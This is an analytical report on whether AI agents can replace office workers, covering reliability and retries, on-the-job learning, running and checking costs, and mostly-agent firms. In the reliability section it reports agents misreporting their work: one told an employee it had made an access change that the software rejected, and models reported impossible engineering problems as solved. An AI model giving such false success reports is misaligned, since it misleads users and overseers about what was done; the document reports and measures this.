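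Suppose an agent does 100 reconciliations and gets ten wrong, and a reviewer catches nine of the ten without rejecting any correct work. If the errors are random, a second attempt fixes about eight of the nine, and further retries bring the total to about 99 correct. If the agent repeats the same mistakes every time, retries fix none of them and a person has to do all nine, which is still much better than checking all 100. But if the reviewer misses half the errors, even unlimited retries leave about five unidentified errors among the 100 reconciliations.

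Agents' errors are often hard to detect. Li and colleagues analysed almost 80,000 failed runs and found that 85% appeared to end normally. In two thirds, the agent had also changed a record and its last tool call had shown no error. In one case, an employee asked for greater access to an internal program. The software rejected the agent's request because the employee already had basic access, but the agent told the employee that it had made the change.

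*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) documents a similar failure in engineering. An agent reviewing another agent's work may not catch such cases, since the automated judge of freelance projects was far too lenient. Some bookkeeping errors are easier for a reviewer to catch because the totals disagree with a simple calculation, but an expense in the wrong category leaves the totals unchanged.

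Errors also tend to recur. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs at the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. Zhao cites a calculation that the 50% horizon on METR's tasks becomes only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when an agent must succeed four times in a row. With a constant failure rate and independent runs, it would be four times shorter. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that when GPT or Claude models fail a task they can sometimes pass, the failing runs all make the same error about 74% of the time. It also finds that models from different developers share errors, so using another developer's model as a reviewer may not help much. Toloka sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but its result agrees with the repeated runs in METR's data.

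Retries work best when a program can check the result. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 96.5% of problems at least once in three attempts but only 77.1% on all three. With a perfect check, a company could keep the correct attempts and get close to 96.5%.

The best model for a company that can test several attempts may not be the best one for unsupervised work. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 at least once in five attempts, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra fully solved 15 tasks in all five attempts, and Opus 5.5 only nine. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for a company with a good test for correct solutions, and Astra for one that gets a single attempt.

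Many office tasks allow only one attempt. For example, an agent that has paid a supplier might pay twice if it starts again. Retries also failed to make up for difficult conditions in the study of hazardous environments. For 12 of the 13 models that made four attempts, the best attempt in the hazardous version was still worse than a single attempt in the clean one.

### High reliability may be delayed rather than stalled

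METR's trend supports the view that agents take longer to reach high reliability but keep progressing toward it. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon (every 204 days versus every 207). Hamilton's k also stayed near 0.6 as models improved. If the curve keeps its shape, agents will eventually succeed 99% of the time on tasks they now complete half the time.

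The formulas in the table give a rough estimate of the delay. Under the constant-rate model, requiring 99% success shortens a 16-hour horizon by a factor of 69. Growing back to 16 hours would take about six doublings, or 22 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and 43 months if they double every seven. Under Hamilton's formula, it would take about ten doublings, or roughly three years on the fast trend and six on the slow one.

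Nobody has tested whether the trend holds at 99%. METR expects that it does, but measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Researchers would also need about 300 successes in a row on a task to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails it less than 1% of the time. Twenty successes in twenty runs only rules out failure rates above about 14%, so Astra could still fail one time in ten on some of the 231 tasks it always passed.

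The evidence therefore suggests there is no plateau at the levels of reliability that researchers have measured, but it does not show what is happening at 99%. Companies with repetitive work could test this. If someone checked every reconciliation, the bookkeeping practice's forty clients a month would provide 300 results in about eight months. The agent would have to stay the same throughout, which the practice might not be able to verify. When the engineering study retested Claude Opus 5, one of the model's scores fell by more than its earlier runs had varied, and the study could not determine whether the model had changed or was less consistent than it had seemed.

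## Can an agent learn a job the way an employee does?

Agents cannot yet learn a job the way an employee does. An agent can store and search a record of everything it has done, but in 2026 tests agents used only a modest part of their experience to improve their work. An agent could reconcile a café's accounts correctly every month for two years without learning any more about the owner after the first week.

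### Patel's objection

Patel described this problem in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce the show by tidying automatic transcripts, choosing clips to post and co-writing essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten. He kept hiring people because they improve. His editors had noticed many small things on their own, thought about what the audience liked and changed how they worked. A user can reword a model's instructions, but Patel found no way to give a model general feedback that led to similar improvement.

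Models do learn within a session. When Patel co-wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them. Its suggestions then improved because it could read his corrections. When the session ended, it lost what it had learned about his taste.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. The comparison fits some jobs better than others, since a new bookkeeper can learn a good deal from a predecessor's notes. The strength of the objection depends on how much of a job people have to learn by doing it.

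Patel thought that share was large. He expected that if AI progress stopped that June, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even though models could do many of the separate tasks. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out one familiar face among a thousand but usually can't explain how.

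Much of what an employee knows is unwritten but easy to explain. A bookkeeper, for example, could tell a colleague in one sentence that a café's owner pays the flour supplier in cash. Knowledge that is tacit in Polanyi's sense is much harder to explain, such as how to tell that a set of figures looks wrong before anyone has found the error, or that a client is worried about money from the wording of an email.

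Models learn little about a small firm's habits from training, because those habits seldom appear in the text that developers collect. Written briefs have the same gap, because people can't put some of what they know into words and rarely think to mention what everyone in the office takes for granted.

A model can in principle learn tacit knowledge. Language models write grammatical sentences without anyone programming the rules, because they trained on an enormous number of examples. The café has very few examples to offer, since its bookkeeper may have made a certain kind of judgment six times in two years, and the ledger shows only the results. A model would have to learn from those six, and Epoch AI found that even the leading models were poor at picking up a pattern from examples.

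### An odd request from the café

Suppose the café's owner emails the practice in April and asks it to leave half of the Easter market takings out of the café's sales, as it did last year. The café's card reader took $6,000 at the market.

An employee who has kept the café's books for two years remembers that last year it shared its stall with a cheesemaker who had no card reader, so half the money in the café's account was hers. The employee also remembers the owner saying on the phone in November that the cheesemaker was about to retire, so calls to check and learns that this year's partner was a florist, who is due a third. The correct entry is $4,000 of sales and $2,000 owed to the florist.

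An agent that starts afresh sees what looks like a request to hide income. It might refuse and offend an honest client, or follow the instruction and understate sales by $1,000. A better agent would ask whose money the other half is. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. Here, one question would be enough for the agent to match the employee without knowing anything about the café. But an owner who has to explain the business again every month may go back to a human bookkeeper.

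### What each form of memory keeps

*Continual Learning Exam*, a test of agents described below, uses one formula for all the ways an agent could learn from a job:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers its developer sets in training; s is the agent's stored material, such as notes and past conversations; e is new experience; and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. Context windows, summaries, notes and search change only s, while fine-tuning and learning during use change θ.

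**A long context window** keeps the exact record. If the café's whole file fits, the agent can see last year's $3,000 payment to the cheesemaker and work out what the request means. Models have become much better at finding things in long texts. On a test of picking the right one of eight similar passages, Astra scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for OpenAI's previous leading model. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, a million tokens is about four weeks of a person's thought during full-time work, and two years is 24 million. Much of that isn't worth keeping, but a person or a program has to choose what to drop. The window also holds only what reached the agent as text, so it leaves out the November phone call unless the practice transcribed it.

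**Summaries** take up far less room, but they tend to leave out the reasons for decisions. Patel describes Claude Code undoing an optimization that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary didn't say why they had made it. A summary of the café's file might include the rule that half the market takings are not sales, but not why. The agent would then apply last year's rule to this year's florist, and would have less reason to ask about it than an agent with no memory.

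**Notes and search** solve part of that problem. With the Codex feature that OpenAI launched alongside Astra, the model doesn't have to keep compressing its work into a single summary, and it can look up an earlier test result or requirement that its notes omit. The agent could also find the cheesemaker's payment this way, but only if it suspected there was something to find, whereas the employee remembers the retirement without looking for it. OpenAI presents the feature as a help for long sessions, such as debugging a complex program. A practice would still have to organize the records of two years of separate jobs.

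**Fine-tuning on company records** changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of the firm's own work. The model learns directly from the examples, so it can pick up a house style that nobody has put into words. Fine-tuning suits frequent, stable patterns but is a poor way to store one fact about one client. The examples also show what people did more often than they show why. Further training can damage what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers first described in 1989. A firm that switches to a newer model has to fine-tune again, whereas it could copy its notes across.

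**Updating weights during use** comes closest to how a person learns. One method, test-time training, turns whatever the model is working on into a training exercise and updates the model as it works. This counts as continual learning only if the useful updates last into later work. The model may still forget what it learned earlier. It is also harder to supervise, because months of checked work are weaker evidence of how an agent will behave if its weights change every night.

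### What the 2026 tests found

A rising score over a series of tasks doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting every problem afresh. The measure they call gain is

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

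If the maximum score is 1, an agent that scores 0.40 when it starts afresh and 0.55 with experience has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

The test covers six kinds of work, each with a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by doing the work. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

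Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its full history in the context window and no special memory software. When the same model kept its own notes instead, its gain was 18.2%. ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after every problem, was the most expensive system to run and gained only 8.6%. Agents often held on to early beliefs after feedback had disproved them. They also relied too heavily on the most recent problems.

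A gain of 100% is probably impossible, because an agent has nothing to learn from when it meets its first problem. The models are also older than Astra, which is much better at using long texts. Still, in the comparison between kinds of memory, add-on software mostly made performance worse, which is discouraging for companies that hope to solve the problem that way.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 job roles, each made up of five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer first compares two versions of a chip design, then uses that comparison to diagnose a fault, adapt a fix, support a security review and write to customers. Agents kept their memories from one assignment to the next, but their weights stayed fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments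 and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks when allowed a second attempt after feedback on the first. Across 17 combinations of model and scaffold, the feedback and second attempt typically added only 5.3 percentage points.

The 47.7% score is weaker evidence of learning than the test's name suggests. To pass an assignment, an agent has to meet every one of about 27 criteria, and after a failure all the later assignments in the ladder count as failed too. An agent that learned nothing but passed 76% of the assignments it reached would get almost the same score and finish 25% of the ladders. The later assignments are harder, so learning could be offsetting the extra difficulty, but the overall score can't show whether it is.

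Other tests are designed to separate the two. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents 100 related tasks in each of five fields, and compares doing them in sequence with doing each one independently. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays, or about two months, during which user feedback changes the office's rules. In many jobs, a new employee would only be starting to be useful after that long.

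### Evidence from experienced programmers

The best-known evidence that job context matters is a randomized trial by METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

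Missing context was one likely cause of the slowdown, which was greater on the kinds of task that programmers said they knew best. One compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong part of the code. Another said the model didn't know that an odd case made one particular line necessary, and that this was very hard to explain to it. AI could be a great help on unfamiliar work, and a programmer using one tool for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours.

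However, the 19% slowdown does not measure the effect of missing context alone. Becker and colleagues identify five likely causes, including programmers' overconfidence in AI and AI output so unreliable that programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions. Everyone in the trial knew their project well, so the study could not compare them with newcomers, and it was too small to support firm conclusions about different kinds of task.

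The follow-up, which began in August 2025, gives weak evidence of the opposite. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
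| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI presumably helped most with those tasks. Others could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

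The returning programmers knew their code at least as well as before, so if the improvement is real, better tools overcame whatever had slowed them down. If context were the main obstacle, AI should also have helped the new group more than the returning group, because the new group included people on smaller and younger projects. The estimates suggest that AI helped the new group less, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

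Later data from OpenAI's engineers also suggest that people can gain a lot from AI on code they know well. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long the work of 41 main contributors to Codex would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' active days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved.

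In all of these studies, a person who knew the project chose the task, explained it and checked the result. The studies are evidence that AI makes a good assistant for an experienced employee, but a drop-in worker would have to supply the context itself.

The same difference affects how to read a time horizon, because METR times people who are new to the project. Suppose a job takes a newcomer eight hours and an established employee two. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing that job, but the job is only two hours of work for the employee.

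### What companies can record and copy

Remote work already leaves a thorough record, because email, chat and documents are in writing and software can transcribe calls. If the practice had transcribed the November call and the agent had searched for the cheesemaker, the agent would have known what the employee knew. Companies could put much of the context for a job into text this way, if staff and clients accept being recorded. Staff would also have to write down the reasons for their decisions, which few people do unprompted.

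*Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* goes further and argues that the limits Patel describes exist only for people who don't use the tools fully, and that 100 hours of tinkering is not enough. Better use would surely help, but even the systems Asawa and colleagues tested, which were built specifically for memory, left most of the possible improvement unrealized.

In the comments on the essay, Greenblatt replied to Patel that he thought people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Further training could work similarly for a model, using colleagues' feedback and the model's own judgment of its results. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples to learn the same thing, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He thought fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would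 probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that no company had yet made it easy to do. He also thought something other than learning held models back on most useful tasks. Later growth in time horizons supports that last point, because agents went from tasks of a few hours to tasks of a week without learning on the job as people do.

Agents also have an advantage that no employee has. Patel pointed out in the same essay that a model could combine what all its copies learn, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. A company can already do a simple version of this with notes. Once one agent records the arrangement with the florist, every other agent at the practice can read it. The note also stays when an employee would have left, though any mistake in it spreads just as easily.

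Even if agents learn slowly, a developer can afford to spend heavily on teaching a skill once, because thousands of copies can then use it. This works well for skills that many employers need, such as operating a popular accounting program. It helps much less with knowledge of one café, because all the examples come from that café and the knowledge is of no use to anyone else.

### Whether Patel has withdrawn the argument

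Patel still holds that current models can't learn a job properly, but he now expects researchers to solve the problem sooner. In December 2025 he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI companies would release early forms of continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also saw the companies' spending as a sign that they doubted models would soon learn on the job. According to a repost titled *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, they were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon pick up such skills at work.

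In November 2026 Patel repeated that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, and said that people who expect GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong". He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks automated AI research will make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress would include the ability to learn on the job.

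Patel argues that researchers can measure such abilities and therefore improve them. He proposes measuring, among other things, how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. That is fast learning within a session, but games have clear rules and quick feedback, while a bookkeeper may wait a year to find out that a judgment was wrong. If AI research speeds up less than Patel expects, his 2025 argument still applies, and his original date of 2032 may be the better forecast.

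## When is an agent cheaper than the person it would replace?

An agent is cheaper when the human pay it saves exceeds the cost of running it and checking its work, including failed attempts. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the best agents of July 2026 were close to breaking even before counting the cost of checking. Running costs are falling quickly, so whether an agent is cheaper will depend more and more on how often it succeeds and how long people spend checking its work.

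### How fast prices are falling

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

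The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first achieves it, by 66% a quarter. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A company that waits a few months before handing a new kind of work to agents may therefore pay much less for it.

Cheaper hardware explains only a little of the fall in prices. Chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The rest must come mostly from more efficient models and software, or from lower profit margins. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, suspected that investors were subsidizing part of the fall, because AI companies have been making large losses. If so, some prices could rise again when the companies need to make a profit.

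Across the whole market, prices have fallen far more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with estimates of each model's capability based on benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell about 40% a year (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 59%), but it did not fall between January and July 2026. The models' average list price rose slightly over the whole period, so all of the decline came from newer models being more capable. A company that always buys the latest model may therefore get better work without spending less.

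The two estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score and count its full cost per question. Zhu tracks the price per token across models of every level, whether or not they are good value. An employer needs to know the cost of a finished piece of work. Zhu tried to estimate that too, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The only available counts of tokens per task dated from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number in earlier months.

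### Why the bill can rise anyway

As AI gets cheaper, companies tend to spend the savings on better models and longer runs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

An agent's cost also depends heavily on which model it uses. Input prices in the dataset behind *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) range from one cent per million tokens for some very small models to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro. The median fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026. However, cheaper models don't lower the cost of work that only an expensive model can do.

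Prices also depend on whether there are enough chips to run all the agents that companies want. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, so memory speed can matter more than computing speed, and new chips can add more capacity to run agents than their computing speed suggests. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

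Demand may be growing even faster. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. If that continued, the price of the best models would rise and many users would switch to smaller ones. The demand figure is rough, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. But individual users can increase their demand very quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that the list-price value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month. A year of such growth would multiply it by about 4,000, so that rate can't last long.

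### Does an hour's work cost more when the task is longer?

If agents complete longer tasks only by spending far more on each hour of work, companies might be unable to afford the abilities that METR measures. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) looked for signs of this in a METR chart of how each model's 50% time horizon grew as METR let it spend more on a task. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work, which he compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

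Each model had a point where its hourly cost was lowest, at 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 and $40 for OpenAI's o3. Past that point, extra spending bought less and less. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would mean that real use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He also warned that METR had based its price estimates for the OpenAI models on o1, an expensive older model, so they could be several times too high.

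METR's later records of individual runs are evidence against this. They make it possible to compare the price of the tokens a model used on each task with the human cost of that task. On successful runs near their 50% horizon, recent frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and this share has not risen as horizons have grown. Even a spending limit of one thirty-second of the human cost would barely have slowed progress. The horizon within that limit would still have doubled about every three months since 2024.

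The method behind the chart explains much of the disagreement. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, and those tasks need a large budget. GPT-5 needed a spending limit of more than $10 a task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore greatly overstates the cost of an hour of work.

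The 3% figure also has weaknesses. It relies on estimated token prices, and the tasks a model completes may just be the cheap ones. Still, the comparison over time is better evidence than Ord's chart, because it covers more models and uses each model's cost on each task.

High initial prices also tend to fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord compared only models that were the best available when released, and so left out how cheaply later models can do the same work. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the cost still fell by about two thirds in eight months. Benchmarks may exaggerate such savings, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially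 well on them and are more brittle elsewhere.

For software tasks like METR's, then, the cost of running agents is probably not a further barrier beyond their limited ability. This is less clear for freelance projects, where Fable 5's budget of $150 a project was 24% of the average price of the work and 75% of the median price.

### When it pays to try an agent first

A client with a project to commission can hire a freelancer at once, or try an agent and hire the freelancer only if the agent fails. Let V be the freelancer's price, p the agent's chance of success, c the cost of running the agent and k the cost of checking its work. Trying the agent first costs, on average,

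c + k + (1 − p)V.

The client pays for the agent and the check every time, and for the freelancer only when the agent fails. This is less than V when

pV > c + k.

Trying the agent first therefore pays when the success rate times the human price is greater than the cost of the agent plus checking. Dividing both sides by p gives the same rule in terms of the cost per accepted deliverable, which is all spending on agents and checking divided by the number of pieces of work a client would accept:

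(c + k) / p < V.

The mean price of a project in the Remote Labor Index is $632.60. If the agents had spent their whole budgets, the results before checking would have been:

| Agent | Success rate | Average saving in freelancers' pay | Budget cap | Balance before checking | Agent cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 | −$50 | $949 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 | +$3 | $600 |
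| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 | −$10 | $800 |

The most capable agent has the worst balance because its cap is three times as high as the others'. A company that chose the agent with the highest automation rate could pay more for each usable piece of work.

The cost of checking the agent's work then removes Opus 4.8's small advantage. An evaluator for the index needed 11 minutes on average, which at $50 an hour would cost about $9 and turn the $3 gain into a $6 loss. A real client would probably need longer, because the evaluators could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version.

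#### What the caps leave out

Actual spending was probably lower than these caps. The Center for AI Safety set them high enough that agents would not reach them on too many projects, and it has not published the average amount spent. After paying $9 for checking, a client would save money if Fable 5 cost less than $91 a project on average, or if Opus 4.8 cost less than $44. Either is possible, so we can't tell from the published results whether using these agents already saved money.

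The saving could also be smaller than $100, because the calculation assumes that the projects an agent completes are worth as much as the average one, and the median price is only $200. If Fable 5's successes were worth $200 each on average, it would save only $32 a project in freelancers' pay and would have to spend less than $23 to be worth trying.

The index's "dollars earned" measure would settle this. Scale Labs defines it as the total human price of the projects an agent completes successfully. Dividing that total by the number of projects attempted gives the true average saving, without assuming that successes are typical. The index's "cost savings" measure is less useful for a buyer because it records a failed project as a saving of 0%, although a client who pays $150 for a failed attempt and then hires a freelancer has lost $150.

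The calculation also assumes that the client catches every failure and that failures do no harm. Suppose that a share u of all projects are faulty work that gets past the check, and that each one causes a loss L on top of the cost of hiring the freelancer later. The rule becomes

pV > c + k + uL.

The center's automated judge was too lenient. The gap between its pass rate for Opus 4.8 and the human reviewers' means that it passed faulty work on at least 10.5% of all projects. If each of those failures caused a $500 loss, the average loss would be $52 a project, nearly all of the $53 that Opus 4.8 saves. Once such losses are counted, automated checking may be more expensive than a person, even if it costs almost nothing to run.

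Some omissions make agents look worse than they are. A freelancer might charge less to finish an agent's incomplete work than to start again. A client could also assign agents only the kinds of projects they usually complete. If the client could rule out half the projects in advance without losing any successes, Fable 5's success rate on the other half would be 31.6%, and the average saving would rise to about $200, enough to cover the agent's whole budget and almost an hour of checking.

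### Which change matters most

In the first row of the next table, Fable 5 spends its full $150 and a person checks each project for 11 minutes. Each later row changes only what it lists.

| Change | Average gain or loss per project |
|---|---|
| None | −$59 |
| Running the agent costs 40% less | +$1 |
| Running the agent costs 13 times less | +$79 |
| The success rate doubles to 31.6% | +$41 |
| Checking takes two hours | −$150 |
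| Running the agent is free, but checking takes two hours | $0 |
| The success rate doubles, running costs fall 13-fold and checking takes two hours | +$88 |

A year of falling prices would change the result, even at the slower rate that Zhu measured, provided the agent used no more tokens. At the rate that Roodman and Bye measured, running costs would fall in that year from $150 to about $12, so further price cuts could save only about $12 more. In the earlier example of the café's monthly books, where agents cost $15 and checking costs $150, making the agents free would save less than cutting ten minutes from each hour of checking.

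Raising the success rate could save far more. Each extra percentage point saves $6.33 a project, so going from 15.8% to 100% would save $533. Each extra hour of checking cancels out the savings from eight percentage points. More successful agents could therefore raise the total cost if their faults were harder to find and the extra checking cost more than the savings in freelancers' pay.

For an agent that costs $150 to run on a project, that running cost is currently the biggest factor in whether it is cheaper than a person. Once running costs fall, the comparison will depend on how often the agent succeeds and how much it costs to check its work.

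The same rule also limits how long a task can be before using an agent stops paying. Suppose that human pay, running costs and checking all rise in proportion to the length of the task, and that an agent's chance of success follows Ord's constant-rate model from the discussion of reliability, p = (1/2)^(t/h). If running the agent costs 3% of the human price, trying it first pays when

(1/2)^(t/h) > 0.03 + q,

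where q is the cost of checking as a share of the human price. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the longest task worth trying is:

| Change | No checking cost | Checking costs 10% of human pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 hours | 47 hours |
| Running costs fall tenfold | 134 hours | 52 hours |
| The time horizon doubles | 162 hours | 94 hours |

When checking costs 10% of the human price, cutting the agent's price tenfold adds only about five hours to the longest task worth trying, while doubling its horizon adds 47. The exact lengths aren't reliable, because the constant-rate model fits some agents badly. The comparison depends less on the model, since someone would still have to pay for checking even if the agent were free. If the work needs human checking, a forecast based only on falling token prices will therefore predict cheap remote workers too early.

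### What companies spend

Some companies already let employees spend heavily on AI. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. At Ord's figure of $120 an hour for a human engineer, an eight-hour day costs $960, so the limit is nearly a third of an engineer's pay. Average spending could be much lower.

Use at Meta is reportedly broader, with 85,000 employees using 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each. Most of these were probably input. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about one million output tokens per employee a day, a fifth of what $300 would buy from Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies pay for AI on top of wages. This spending suggests that managers expect AI to make their staff more productive, but it doesn't show that an agent could do an employee's job for less.

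*Companies Replaced Workers With AI* (Puri, 2026) reports a widely quoted figure: 75% of organizations that had replaced employees with AI found that it cost more than it saved. Puri credits the figure to industry data reported by ZDNET, a technology news site, which is too little detail to identify the original publisher, the companies questioned or the costs they counted. Treating 75% as a measured failure rate would therefore be a mistake. Companies that cut staff before mid-2026 were also using weaker agents than today's.

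Replacing staff could still cost more than the break-even rule predicts, because the rule assumes that a person is available at the old price whenever the agent fails. A company that has dismissed its bookkeeper may have to hire, at short notice, an outside accountant who charges more and doesn't know the clients. If the replacement cost 20% more than the original freelancer in the index, Fable 5's failures would add $107 to the average project, more than the $100 that its successes save.

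## Could a company staffed mostly by agents make a profit?

A company staffed mostly by agents could make a profit if its human staff needed only a few minutes to direct and check each hour's worth of agent work. No public trial has yet shown such a company making a profit. Agents have run office vending machines profitably, but in 2026 trials they lost money on a shop, a café and all 23 online businesses they ran.

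### What 100 hours of work would cost

Suppose a firm pays people $50 an hour for work that takes them 100 hours, so its labor costs $5,000. Agents then take over 90 hours' worth of the work at $5 per hour's worth, or $450, and people do the other ten hours for $500. People also spend m minutes briefing, checking and correcting for every hour's worth of work the agents do. In dollars, the new total is

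450 + 500 + 90 × (m/60) × 50 = 950 + 75m.

| Oversight per agent-hour | Human hours | Total cost | Saving | Most the same staff could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $950 | $4,050 | 10 times as much |
| 10 minutes | 25 | $1,700 | $3,300 | 4 times |
| 30 minutes | 55 | $3,200 | $1,800 | 1.8 times |
| 54 minutes | 91 | $5,000 | $0 | 1.1 times |

An agent-hour here means work that would take a person an hour, however long the agent runs.

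The last column implies a limit on growth. Even with no oversight, every 100 hours' worth of output needs ten hours of human work. If that work proceeds at human pace, the same staff can produce at most ten times as much, however fast the agents are and however many the firm rents. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Ten minutes of oversight cuts the limit to four times, and half an hour cuts it to less than two.

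The example's $50 an hour is low for the people who remain, because they do the hardest tenth of the work and catch the agents' mistakes. A firm would want its most experienced staff for that. If they cost $100 an hour, the saving disappears at about 24 minutes of oversight instead of 54.

The break-even rule for a single task also leaves out fixed costs, which a firm pays whether or not it has work. Suppose insurance, software and finding customers cost $1,000 for every 100 hours sold, and customers pay $6,500 for those hours. The human firm makes a profit of $500, while the mostly-agent firm, with ten minutes of oversight, makes $3,800 if customers still pay the same price.

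### Patel's case for fully automated firms

Patel argued in January 2025 that this kind of arithmetic leaves out the main advantage of AI workers. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he says most people imagine everyone having a very smart assistant and overlook that AI workers, because they are digital, "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed".

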